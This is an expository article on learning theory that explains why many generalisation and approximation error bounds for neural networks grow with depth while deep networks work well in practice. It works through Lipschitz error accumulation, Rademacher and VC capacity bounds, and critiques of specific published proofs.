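# Why deep neural networks work when many error bounds grow with the number of layers

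## The puzzle and the terms needed to state it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples, in the hope that they will also be right for other inputs. The function is computed in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple fixed nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the new list to the next layer. The depth of a network is the number of layers with weights. Its width is the number of units in a layer, which is the length of the list the layer outputs. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers, and it is the method behind today's systems for recognising images, writing text and programming.

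Theorists have proved limits on how badly such a network can do on new inputs, and many of these limits loosen with every added layer. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, proved one for networks of depth d trained on m examples. Leaving aside a constant, the size of the inputs and an allowance for an unlucky sample, the gap between the error on new inputs and the error on the training examples is at most

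2^(d−1) × (product of the layers' weight norms) / √m,

where a weight norm measures the size of a layer's weights. An extra layer of norm 1 doubles this guarantee, and it takes four times as many examples to bring it back down. Practice went the other way. Fleuret, in *Benefits of depth*, a set of lecture notes, lists an image network of 16 layers from 2014 and others of 34 to 152 layers from 2015, and observes that deeper designs tend to be more accurate. At depth 16 the factor 2^(d−1) is 32,768; at depth 152 it is about 3 × 10^45. (The theorem is for plain networks and the image networks have more elaborate wiring, so these figures only illustrate the growth.) Why do networks improve while guarantees of this kind get worse?

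### Layers, residual connections and transformers

Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, write a layer as z_k = σ(W_k z_(k−1) + b_k), where z_(k−1) is the incoming list, W_k is a table of weights (a matrix), b_k is a list of constants, and σ is the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. The last layer usually omits σ. The other layers need it because a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum, so without σ any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. Layers before the output layer are called hidden layers. Depth counts both the hidden layers and the output layer, so a network with one hidden layer has depth 2. Mukherjee and Talukdar count only hidden layers and call the same network a 1-layer network. This difference causes much confusion in the literature.

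In a ReLU network, σ(t) = max(0, t), so a unit passes positive sums through and turns negative ones into zero. Two such units are enough to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Let h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and let the output be h₁ − 2h₂. The inputs (1, 0) give 1 − 0 = 1, and (1, 1) give 2 − 2 = 0. The output of any ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at creases.

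A residual network adds each layer's input to its output. Sonoda and Murata (2018), in *Transport Analysis of Infinitely Deep Neural Network*, write such a layer as g(x) = x + f(x), so the weights only have to produce the correction f. A layer with f = 0 returns its input unchanged, so it does no harm. Engineers consider this direct connection from input to output key to training networks of more than 1,000 layers.

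Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use residual connections throughout. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, whose length is the model's width. Each transformer layer makes two corrections to these lists. The attention step adds a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, and the feed-forward step adds the output of a small network that works on each token separately. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) gives 12 layers and a width of 768 for GPT-2-small, an early language model, and describes frontier models as differing from it in width, depth and training data rather than in structure. The six open models in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) have between 40 and 88 layers. A model can grow a great deal without getting deeper. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers and a width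 of 7,168, the same as its predecessor V3, although according to *DeepSeek V4 Technical Details* (2026) the number of weights rose from 671 billion to 1.6 trillion. These counts treat one attention step plus one feed-forward step as a single layer. Each such layer contains several weight matrices in succession, so the depth in the strict sense is some multiple of the reported number.

### Three sources of test error

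A network can do badly on new inputs for quite different reasons, and depth affects them differently. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, separate them by comparing four functions. Let f* be the best predictor of any kind, f_F the best one in the family under study (say, all networks of a given shape), f_n the member of the family with the lowest error on the training examples, and f̃ the one that the training procedure actually delivers. Write E for the expected error on new inputs. Then

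E(f̃) − E(f*) = [E(f_F) − E(f*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f_F)] + [E(f̃) − E(f_n)].

The middle terms cancel, so this identity requires no assumptions. The brackets are, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. A larger family lowers the approximation error and typically raises the estimation error. More examples lower the estimation error. Bottou and Bousquet do not say whether the optimisation error generally rises or falls as the family grows.

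XOR illustrates this trade-off. Suppose that all four input pairs are equally likely and that the training set contains three of them, with correct answers. A single threshold unit (depth 1) answers 1 on one side of a straight line and 0 on the other. No line gets all four XOR answers right, but a line can fit any three, so the best such unit gets one pair in four wrong. If it fits the three training pairs, it must get the fourth wrong. A suitable network of depth 2 can represent XOR exactly, but it can also fit the three training pairs and get the fourth wrong.

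| Network, after perfect training on three pairs | Approximation error | Estimation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Depth 2, right on the missing pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Depth 2, wrong on the missing pair | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The extra layer removes the approximation error but makes estimation error possible. Which of the two lower rows applies depends on which solution the training procedure tends to find among those that fit the data equally well. The optimisation error is zero in all three rows only because the example assumes perfect training; in practice, training a depth-2 network may stall before it fits even three pairs.

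Theorems about estimation usually bound the gap between training and test error. If that gap is at most g for every network in the family, the estimation error is at most 2g, because f_n does at least as well as f_F on the training examples. The gap and the estimation error are still different quantities. For example, the single unit above has a gap of 1/4 (no training errors, one test error in four) but no estimation error, since no other single unit would have done better. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that analyses that start from a family of networks often assume that training finds the minimum, which sets the optimisation error to zero.

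### Upper bounds, lower bounds and what they permit

Many of the bounds depend on how much a network can stretch the distance between two inputs. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can multiply that distance. It is 3 for f(x) = 3x and 1 for ReLU. For a weight matrix, it is the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm, another common measure, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A matrix that doubles one number and halves another has spectral norm 2 and Frobenius norm √4.25, about 2.06. Because ReLU's Lipschitz constant is 1, the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole ReLU network. Jiao and colleagues use a similar product with a different norm.

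Suppose the odd layers of a ReLU network double the first number and halve the second, and the even layers do the reverse. After ten layers, the product of the spectral norms is 1,024. But each pair of layers cancels out, so positive inputs come through unchanged and the network's Lipschitz constant is 1. The product is a correct upper bound on the Lipschitz constant at every depth, but it doubles with every layer, while the constant does not grow with depth.

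An upper bound is a value that the error provably does not exceed, and a lower bound is one that it provably does not fall below. An upper bound can grow with depth even while the error shrinks. If networks of depth d had error 1/d, for example, the statement "the error is at most 2^d" would be true for every d, but useless. To show that the error itself grows, one needs a lower bound that grows. A better proof can also reduce an upper bound's growth with depth without any change to the networks. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) removed the explicit exponential factor from guarantees like the one above, and *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) often removes the remaining square-root factor too, although the product of norms stays and can itself grow with depth.

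Neyshabur and colleagues also proved a lower bound. If only the overall size of the weights is limited, the number of examples needed to learn the whole family grows exponentially with depth in the worst case. No guarantee based only on that limit can avoid this growth, but the network that training selects may not be one of the bad cases. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, notes that bounds on a whole family are often vacuous for big networks, meaning that they permit any error at all, while the effective complexity seems much smaller. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) says that for some architectures in use, the classical trade-off between approximation and estimation suggests that learning should be impossible, but does not prove it. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) derives guarantees from the trained network instead of the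 family, and reports that they are orders of magnitude tighter than those from model size or products of norms.

### One hidden layer is enough, if it is wide enough

The universal approximation theorem seems to make depth unnecessary. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, any tolerance ε > 0, and any continuous activation function that is not a polynomial, there is a network with one hidden layer that stays within ε of the function everywhere on the region. Mukherjee and Talukdar trace early versions to George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, and Kurt Hornik with two co-authors, all in 1989 and by different methods; Moshe Leshno and colleagues found the exact condition on the activation function in 1993.

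With one input, the proof works by approximating the target with a staircase function. Let the target have Lipschitz constant C on the interval from 0 to 1, and cut the interval into C/ε equal pieces (rounded up). Give each piece one hidden unit that switches from 0 to 1 at the start of the piece, and weight the unit by the amount the target has changed since the start of the previous piece. The target changes by at most ε within a piece, so the staircase's error is at most ε. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this takes 1,000 units.

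With more inputs, the pieces become cells of a grid, and the number of units required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a construction with two hidden layers that takes about (1/δ)^d units for d inputs (d is not the depth here) and cells of side δ. At δ = 0.1, that is on the order of 100 units for two inputs and ten billion for ten. A smooth target requires fewer units. For functions of n variables with m bounded derivatives, one hidden layer needs about ε^(−n/m) units to reach error ε. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016) explain in *Why and When Can Deep* that no reasonable method does better if the target is known only to be smooth.

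So the theorem guarantees that a wide enough network exists but does not give its width. Deep networks are universal too, so universality is no reason to prefer either deep or shallow networks. The theorem also covers only approximation error. It gives no procedure for finding the weights and no estimate of how many examples the search would need. *Mathematics of Data Science* states that universality "sheds little light on the success of deep learning".

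### Why theorists doubted that depth should help

Before about 2015, it was reasonable to expect little from extra layers. Sonoda and Murata give one reason for each kind of error. For approximation error, shallow models can already approximate any function. For estimation error, various shallow models attain the best worst-case rate at which error can fall as the sample grows. For optimisation error, extra layers seemed only to complicate the error surface that training descends.

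Early experiments suggested the same thing. *Backpropagation neural nets with one and two hidden layers* (De Villiers and Barnard, 1993) compared networks of depth 2 and depth 3 on a range of data distributions. The deeper networks fell more often into bad local minima, settings of the weights that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. Otherwise the two kinds performed similarly. This looks like a weak test now, because the data were artificial clusters in two dimensions. Even a grid can cover two dimensions with relatively few points, so depth could offer little gain in efficiency.

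In their textbook *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) ask, if one sufficiently large hidden layer is adequate for most functions, "why would anyone ever use more?" One reason they give is that the single layer can need to be very large. One hidden layer of 2^n threshold units can compute any yes-or-no function of n binary inputs, but with two hidden layers, on the order of 2^(n/2) units are enough. For n = 20, that is roughly a million units versus a thousand, up to a constant factor. They also warn that such results describe what a class of networks can represent, and do not guarantee that training will find the weights or that the trained network will work well on new data.

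Not everyone shared this doubt. Poggio and colleagues quote a 1999 survey by Allan Pinkus, who saw reason to conjecture that two hidden layers might be significantly more promising than one. They also quote a 2003 article by Poggio and Stephen Smale, who found no general argument in learning theory for machines with many layers and called this "somewhat of a puzzle", because the visual cortex is strongly hierarchical and layered systems were already outperforming others in several engineering applications.

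### What proofs, experiments and measurements can show

A proof holds for every network and target that meets its assumptions, but it does not show whether photographs or English sentences meet them. Nor does a proof that good weights exist show that training reaches them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) therefore clearly separates theorems, proof sketches and empirical laws, and notes that one phenomenon may be idealised in several incompatible ways.

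Controlled experiments that vary depth and hold other things fixed can show that depth itself lowers the error in a given setting. Choosing what to hold fixed is difficult because an added layer also adds weights and computation. On artificial tasks, the experimenter knows the structure of the target and can check whether depth helps where a theorem predicts it. Results on images and text matter more but are harder to explain. Measurements inside a trained model, such as the change in its output when one removes a layer, show how much the layers contribute to that model's output. They can be evidence against an explanation that requires every layer to do something different. They cannot show how well a shallower model would have done with the same training, because that requires training a second model.

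## Proofs in which approximation error accumulates from layer to layer

The simplest bounds that grow with depth are on approximation error, and deriving them takes little more than the definition of a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the target function is a composition of stages, like a deep network, and each stage of the network approximates the corresponding stage of the target with a small error. Every stage after the first then receives slightly wrong inputs and may magnify their errors.

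### The layer-by-layer formula

Start with two stages. The target is f₂(f₁(x)) and the network computes g₂(g₁(x)), where g₁ stays within e₁ of f₁, and g₂ within e₂ of f₂, for every input. Adding and subtracting f₂(g₁(x)) gives

f₂(f₁(x)) − g₂(g₁(x)) = [f₂(f₁(x)) − f₂(g₁(x))] + [f₂(g₁(x)) − g₂(g₁(x))].

In the first bracket the same function f₂ acts on two inputs that differ by at most e₁, so the bracket is at most K₂e₁, where K₂ is the Lipschitz constant of f₂. The second bracket compares f₂ and g₂ at the same input, so it is at most e₂. A third stage multiplies the total by K₃ and adds e₃, and so on. For L stages,

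total error ≤ e₁K₂K₃⋯K_L + e₂K₃⋯K_L + … + e_(L−1)K_L + e_L.

Each stage's error is multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all later stages. Dahmen (2022), in *Compositional Sparsity, Approximation Classes, and Parametric Transport Equations*, calls the two-stage step folklore, and versions of it turn up all over the literature on deep networks. Here is what it gives for ten stages that each have error 0.001 and the same constant K:

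| K | Bound on the total error | Part due to the first stage | Part due to the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.023 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | just under 0.002 | 0.000002 | 0.001 |

The bound grows exponentially with the number of stages when K is above 1, and linearly when K = 1. When K is below 1, the bound never exceeds e/(1 − K), where e is the error per stage.

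Without further assumptions, the formula cannot be improved. Suppose each of ten target stages doubles its input, and each network stage doubles its input and adds 0.001. The final error is then exactly 1.023. If the network stages alternately add and subtract 0.001, the error is only 0.341. These errors are small relative to the outputs, which reach 1,024 for inputs between 0 and 1. The bound is less useful when each stage stretches distances locally but keeps its outputs between 0 and 1. Two such outputs can never differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1.023 is vacuous.

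*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) simplifies the sum to L × K^(L−1) × e, where K is the largest of the constants. For K = 2 that is 5.12, five times the full sum. For K = 0.5 it is about 0.00002, which is less than the last stage alone can contribute, so the short form is correct only when K is at least 1. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (Nagler and Langer, 2026) also uses a short form, but avoids this problem by replacing the power with 1 whenever it falls below 1.

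Dahmen's bound is sharper because it multiplies each layer's error by the Lipschitz constant of all the later layers combined, which is at most the product of their separate constants and may be far smaller. In the earlier example, each layer doubles one number and halves the other, and the next layer does the reverse. The later layers combined therefore have constant 1 if there are an even number of them and 2 if there are an odd number. If each of ten layers has an error of 0.001, Dahmen's bound is 0.015, while the bound that uses the product is 1.023.

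Residual layers can also limit the growth. If each of L stages adds to its input a correction with Lipschitz constant 1/L, each stage has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + 1/L, and the product of these constants stays below 2.72 for every L. With an error of 0.001 per stage, the bound is about 0.016 for ten stages and 0.17 for a hundred, so it grows close to linearly with the number of stages.

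### Conditions on the stages

The derivation evaluates g₂ at g₁(x), which may lie outside the range of f₁, so g₂ has to be accurate on a somewhat larger set. Nagler and Langer's theorem accounts for this by requiring each stage to be accurate at every input that the error accumulated so far could produce.

Layers with small average errors can still combine into a network with a large error. Suppose the outputs of f₁ spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and g₁ rounds them to the nearest thousandth. Let g₂ equal f₂ except for extremely narrow spikes of height 1 at the multiples of a thousandth. On the outputs of f₁, the average error of g₂ is almost zero, but the composed network is wrong by about 1 on every input. In *Function approximation by deep networks*, Mhaskar and Poggio (2019) point out that the exact stage and the approximate stage receive inputs with different distributions,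 so no natural average suits both. They conclude that the theory has to use the largest error over all inputs. This makes the formula awkward to combine with learning theory, which mostly works with averages.

The stages also need finite Lipschitz constants. The square root has none near zero, where an input error of 0.000001 can become an output error of 0.001. It is enough for either the target's stages or the network's stages to meet this condition, because the same derivation works with f and g exchanged. Whether the bound is useful also depends on the decomposition. Dahmen recalls a classical theorem that any continuous function of many variables can be composed from sums and functions of one variable. Those one-variable functions can be so irregular that the formula gives no useful bound.

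Finally, each stage of the network must correspond to a stage of the target function. In a proof, the network can be constructed so that this holds, but in a trained network there is usually no way to know what the "correct" output of layer 7, for example, would be.

### The same formula as an argument for depth

Mhaskar and Poggio call their version of this result "good propagation of errors" and use it to argue for deep networks. Their target function is described by a graph in which each node computes a function of a few inputs and passes its output on. The network has the same graph, with a small shallow network at each node. The theorem bounds the error at a node by the node's own approximation error plus a constant times the distance between the exact and approximate inputs. Known results about shallow networks with few inputs therefore extend to deep networks with many inputs, and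 the deep network can be far smaller than a shallow one. *Neural Network Approximations of Compositional Functions With Applications to Dynamical Systems* (2020) also builds deep networks by replacing each node's function with a network.

The theorem assumes one Lipschitz constant for all nodes and a graph that stays fixed while the networks at the nodes get bigger. The accumulated error factor is therefore fixed, and the usual notation for rates omits it. One of Mhaskar and Poggio's examples is a binary tree with 1,024 inputs, ten levels and 1,023 nodes. If every node has error e and the errors of a node's two inputs add up, as in one form of their inequality, the error at the top is at most 1,023e for a Lipschitz constant of 1 and 349,525e for a constant of 2. The guaranteed error at each node here falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of units per node, so the larger constant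 requires about 340 times as many units for the same guarantee. The rate in N is the same in both cases. Adding levels to the tree makes the accumulated factor grow exponentially.

An earlier paper, *Deep vs. Shallow Networks* (Mhaskar and Poggio, 2016), considers a milder setting, in which the maximum sizes of each node's function and of its partial derivatives sum to at most 1. Such a node cannot enlarge the bigger of its two input errors, and the bound for ten levels is only 10e. Both papers are right to call the propagation good under their assumptions, but that result depends on the constants being small or fixed.

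To reach a total error ε with ℓ stages, Nagler and Langer make each stage accurate to about ε/(ℓ(C + 1)^ℓ), where C bounds the size and steepness of the stages. For ten stages and C = 2, the divisor is 590,490. If the hardest stage has as many variables as bounded derivatives, the product of width and depth in each stage's network has to grow by the square root of this divisor, a factor of about 770. They describe the resulting networks as only slightly larger than those for a single stage, which is fair as ε shrinks with ℓ and C fixed, but not as ℓ grows.

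Exponential growth of errors can be offset with relatively few extra weights when precision is easy to increase. In *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) approximate a given wide network by a narrow, much deeper one that stores its intermediate values as strings of bits. A rough estimate of the wide network's Lipschitz constant is exponential in its number of layers. But each extra bit halves the rounding error, so the number of bits only has to be proportional to the number of layers, and the number of weights grows by about that factor too. They argue that better control of the Lipschitz constant could remove this factor.

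### A bound from rescaled remainders

In the proofs so far, each layer approximates its own piece of the target. In McCane and Szymanski's *Some Approximation Bounds for Deep Networks* (2018), each layer instead corrects the error left by the layers before it. The target f has n variables, and the maximum absolute values of f and its partial derivatives up to order m sum to at most 1. The proof starts from the familiar result that one hidden layer of N units can achieve an error of at most cN^(−m/n), for some constant c.

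1. The first layer produces an approximation g₁ whose error is at most δ = c₁N^(−m/n).
2. Dividing the remainder f − g₁ by δ gives a new target f₁, whose size is at most 1.
3. The second layer receives the original inputs and the output g₁, which makes n + 1 inputs. It approximates f₁ by a function g₂ to within c₂N^(−m/(n+1)).
4. The sum g₁ + δg₂ then approximates f to within δ × c₂N^(−m/(n+1)). The third layer starts from the new remainder, and so on.

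After l hidden layers (depth l + 1), the bound is

c^l × N^(−m(ln+1)/(n(n+1))).

Raising l by one adds m/(n+1) to the size of the exponent, so one more layer multiplies the bound by cN^(−m/(n+1)). Everything depends on whether this factor is below 1. For m = 2, n = 3 and N = 100, the power of N is 0.1, and the bound shrinks only if c is below 10:

| Hidden layers | Bound for c = 5 | Bound for c = 10 | Bound for c = 20 |
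|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.46 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.46 | 475 |

McCane and Szymanski acknowledge that the constants pose a difficulty and do not try to estimate them. They nevertheless conclude that the error falls exponentially fast with the number of layers, because they take cN^(−m/n) to be below 1. But that quantity does not determine whether the bound shrinks. In the last column it is 0.93, and the bound still doubles with every layer. Their argument that it is below 1 also fails. They observe that a constant function already has an error below 1, but an upper bound on a small error can still be large. A wider network would help, since for any fixed c the factor by which each layer multiplies the bound drops below 1 once N exceeds c^((n+1)/m), which is 400 units per layer for c = 20.

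### Where the proof breaks down

If the proof were sound, sufficiently wide layers would make the error shrink exponentially with depth for every target in the class. The weak point is the second step, where applying the one-layer result to f₁ requires f₁ to belong to the same smoothness class as f. McCane and Szymanski write only that it is "clearly in" the class. Dividing the remainder by δ brings its size up to at most 1, but it also divides the derivatives by δ, and the class limits those too.

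For example, with m = 2 and one variable, the remainder could be 0.01 sin(5x). Its size is 0.01, its first derivative reaches 0.05 and its second reaches 0.25. These sum to 0.31, so the remainder is in the class. Rescaling it to sin(5x) multiplies all three numbers by 100, so their sum becomes 31. The one-layer result still applies, but with an error bound 31 times as large. In general, if we know only that the remainder is in the class, the rescaled remainder may exceed the limit by a factor of 1/δ. This exactly cancels the gain from the first layer, and the guarantee after two layers is c₂N^(−m/(n+1)), a slower rate than the first layer achieved alone. We would also have to prove that the remainder is in the class, since g₁ can have large weights and therefore large derivatives.

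It seems that no better argument could close the gap, because the proof makes no real use of depth. The rescaled remainder f₁ depends only on the original inputs, so the second layer could do without g₁. The construction would then be a sum of l networks with one hidden layer of N units each, which is the same as one hidden layer with lN units. The same reasoning would therefore prove that shallow networks reach exponentially small errors. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2019), in *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks*, rule this out for the logistic function, an S-shaped activation that McCane and Szymanski explicitly allow. With W weights and any number of layers, the worst error over functions of n variables with smoothness m cannot fall faster than W^(−4m/n). For m = 2 and n = 3, doubling the number of weights cannot keep dividing the worst error by more than about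 6.3. At a fixed width, the number of weights is proportional to the number of layers, so an error that decreased exponentially with depth would eventually fall below this limit. The theorem is therefore false for logistic networks, at least if c is a constant that does not depend on N or l. McCane and Szymanski's two further theorems, on fully connected networks, rely on the same step.

Fitting remainders can still work as a numerical method. Wang and Lai (2023), in *Multi-stage Neural Networks*, trained a network of depth 4 on 300 noiseless values of a smooth function of one variable, and its error stalled at around 10^(−4). They then trained a second network on the rescaled remainder, and after four such stages the error of the sum was close to 10^(−16), the limit of standard computer arithmetic. But the later stages were harder than the first. The remainders oscillated faster as they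 got smaller, with a frequency roughly proportional to size^(−1/6), so a remainder a million times smaller oscillates about ten times as fast, and its second derivative after rescaling is about a hundred times as large. *Spectrum-Informed Multistage Neural Networks* (2024) likewise describes the first remainder as typically a high-frequency function. To fit these remainders, Wang and Lai enlarged the first layer's weights and used a sine as that layer's activation function, and by their rule the fourth stage needed more than 2,800 data points. These experiments contradict the assumption in McCane and Szymanski's proof that every remainder is no harder to fit than the original target.

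### Why the worst case can overstate the error of a trained network

The accumulation formula is sound, but it assumes that every error points in the direction that later layers stretch most. Consider a layer that acts on 100 numbers, doubling one of them and halving the other 99. Its Lipschitz constant is 2, but an error spread at random over all 100 numbers shrinks to about 54% of its length. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018) reports a similar measurement on VGG-19, an image network trained on the CIFAR-10 collection of small pictures. The experimenters added random noise 10% as long as a layer's input to that input, and found that its effect decreased rapidly in higher layers. This is good evidence that errors resembling random noise do not build up in that network. However, approximation errors need not resemble random noise, and the experiment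 did not test errors in the worst direction.

Layers can also remove errors, even with a Lipschitz constant above 1. Two ReLU units can compute max(0, 2t − 0.5) − max(0, 2t − 1.5), which is 0 for every t up to 0.25 and 1 for every t from 0.75. This function has slope 2 in between, but if the correct input is 0 or 1, it removes any error of up to 0.25. In a chain of ten such stages that each add an error of 0.001, each stage removes the error from the one before, so the final error is at most 0.001, while the formula gives 1.023. Networks that represent yes-or-no decisions by values near 0 and 1 could benefit in this way.

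When layers are trained together, only the final output has to be correct, so a later layer can learn to compensate for an earlier layer's error. Suppose the target's first stage outputs its input x, between 0 and 1, unchanged, and its second stage doubles it. A network's first layer computes 1.1x instead, an error of up to 0.1. If the second layer doubles what it receives, the final error is up to 0.2. But if the two layers are trained together, the second can learn to multiply by 2/1.1, which makes the output exactly right. The first layer then differs from the target's first stage by up to 0.1, and the second layer from the second stage by up to 0.2, so the formula gives an error bound of 0.4 even though the actual error is zero.

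## Proofs in which the guaranteed test error worsens with depth

Errors that build up from layer to layer limit what the best possible network can do. Many bounds on estimation error also get worse with depth, because their proofs account for the greater variety of functions that deeper networks can compute, some of which may fit the training examples by chance.

### From capacity to a guarantee

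If someone chooses a function before looking at any data, its error rate on m training examples will differ from its true error rate by roughly 1/√m, as in an opinion poll of m people. This reasoning doesn't apply to a trained network, because training uses the data to choose the function. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is a good chance that somebody gets ten heads. Similarly, a large family of networks is likely to contain some that fit the examples by luck. Since training may pick one of those, the guarantee has to cover every network in the family at once, and the allowance for luck depends on the family's capacity, meaning the variety of answers its members can give.

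Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, start from a standard form of such a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the family satisfies

test error ≤ training error + 2R + 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)),

where R is a measure of capacity called Rademacher complexity, defined below. (The training error here also counts, in part, examples that the function gets right only narrowly.) For a million examples and δ = 0.01 the last term is under 0.005, so almost everything depends on R.

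### VC dimension

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is an older measure based on counting labellings. Let H be a family of functions that output 0 or 1. Each function produces a string of m outputs on m inputs, and Π(m) is the largest number of different strings that H can produce on a set of m inputs. The VC dimension of H is the largest m for which Π(m) = 2^m, so that some set of m inputs can receive every possible labelling. A single threshold unit with two inputs has VC dimension 3, because a line can fit any labels on three of the four points in the XOR example, but no four points in the plane allow all 16 labellings. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

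For ReLU networks with W weights and L layers, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest possible VC dimension lies between

c × W L log(W/L) and C × W L log W

for two constants c and C. Doubling the number of layers with the same number of weights therefore roughly doubles the capacity. For threshold units, the VC dimension is of order W log W and depth has no effect.

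Here the growth with depth is real, because the lower bound also grows. The proof constructs a network that stores labels as the binary digits of n numbers. The first layer selects one of these numbers, and later layers read its digits in order, each digit being the label of one input. By the theorem's formulas, about 33,000 weights in about 5,000 layers can give a million inputs any labels. Such a network needs weights with 1,000 binary digits, and nobody would expect training to produce it.

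VC bounds are of little use for large networks because the VC dimension can exceed the number of weights, which often exceeds the number of training examples. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky add that if a family can fit every labelling of the training set, a method that only counts labellings gives the same result for it as for the family of all functions.

### Rademacher complexity

To take the size of the weights into account, one can ask how well the family fits pure noise. Toss a fair coin for each training input x_i and let ε_i be +1 or −1 accordingly. Then

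R = average over the coin tosses of the largest value of (1/m) Σ ε_i h(x_i) over all h in the family.

A family with only one function has R = 0, because its outputs are unrelated to the coins. If a family's outputs lie between −1 and +1, and it can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the training inputs, then R = 1.

For a network of depth 1, let h(x) = w·x, where the weight vector w has length at most M and each input has length at most B. The sum becomes w·(Σ ε_i x_i)/m, which is largest when w has length M and points in the direction of Σ ε_i x_i. The vector Σ ε_i x_i is the end point of a random walk of m steps, so its average length is at most B√m. Therefore R ≤ MB/√m, regardless of the number of input variables.

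### Where the factor of 2 per layer comes from

Neyshabur and colleagues extend this result to deeper networks by removing one layer at a time, starting from the output. The steps below are for ReLU networks whose layers have Frobenius norms at most M₁, …, M_d.

1. Pull out the output layer's weights. They contribute a factor M_d, and what remains is the length of the vector Σ ε_i σ(g(x_i)), where g(x_i) is the list of weighted sums in the layer below.
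2. That layer has a limited total norm. To fit the coins as well as possible, it should spend all of it on the single unit that fits them best, so the length of a vector becomes the absolute value of one number.
3. Remove the ReLU function σ. This costs a factor of 2.
4. Repeat until only the first layer is left, which is the depth-1 case above.

There are d − 1 ReLU layers, so R ≤ 2^(d−1) × M₁M₂⋯M_d × B/√m. Later papers often round the factor up to 2^d.

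The absolute value causes the doubling in step 3. Without it, the proof could remove any function with Lipschitz constant 1 without increasing the bound. But because of the absolute value, the proof must allow for the sum Σ ε_i σ(…) being either large and positive or large and negative, and it bounds the larger of the two possibilities by their sum. If σ(−z) = −σ(z), which does not hold for ReLU, flipping the signs of the weights turns one case into the other. Neyshabur and colleagues prove a version without the factor for functions with this symmetry, with a limit on the absolute weights entering each unit.

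They also argue that no proof by this kind of induction could avoid exponential growth for ReLU. Their evidence is a small family of functions on three inputs whose complexity rises by a twelfth when one adds a ReLU layer without increasing the norm. This shows that adding a layer can increase complexity, but not that every layer doubles it or that the increases have to multiply.

### From 2^d to the square root of d

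An example from Golowich and colleagues suggests that the factor 2^d comes from the proof. They consider ReLU networks with one unit per layer. After the first layer, each unit with a positive weight only rescales the nonnegative number it receives, so such a network of any depth computes the same kind of function as a single unit whose weight vector has length equal to the product of the norms. Its capacity depends on this product but not on the number of layers.

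Their improvement for general networks is to remove the layers inside an exponential. Write M for the product of the norms and S for mR, the average of the best sum. For any λ > 0, exp(λS) is at most the average of exp(λ × best sum). Each removed layer still puts a factor of 2 in front of that average, but a logarithm at the end turns 2^d into d ln 2:

S ≤ (d ln 2)/λ + MB√m + λM²B²m/2.

The first term falls as λ grows and the last one rises. The best choice of λ gives

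R ≤ (√(2d ln 2) + 1) × MB/√m.

So the per-layer costs now add up instead of multiplying, and balancing the two terms reduces d further to √d.

Here are the two guarantees for inputs of length 1 and a million examples, ignoring constants:

| Quantity | 10 layers of norm 1 | 20 layers of norm 1 | 10 layers of norm 2 | 20 layers of norm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^d × product of norms / √m | 1.02 | 1,049 | 1,049 | 1.1 × 10^9 |
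| √d × product of norms / √m | 0.0032 | 0.0045 | 3.2 | 4,689 |
| Product of norms / √m | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.02 | 1,049 |

With ten layers of norm 2, the bound falls from about 1,049 to about 3.2, but both values are vacuous. Reaching 0.1 would require about 10^14 examples under the older bound and about 10^9 under the newer one. The improvement is large, but the product of the norms still grows exponentially with depth once the norms exceed 1.

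To remove the square root of d as well, *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* replaces d with a sum over layers, in which each term is the product of the spectral norms up to that layer divided by the product of the Frobenius norms. If each spectral norm is half the Frobenius norm, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which stays below 2 at any depth. The sum grows in proportion to depth only if nearly all the early matrices are close to rank 1, so that each passes on little more than a single number. With the constants in the two theorems, and spectral norms half the Frobenius norms, the refined bound is smaller than the bound with the square root of d only beyond about 295 layers, so the gain is mostly theoretical.

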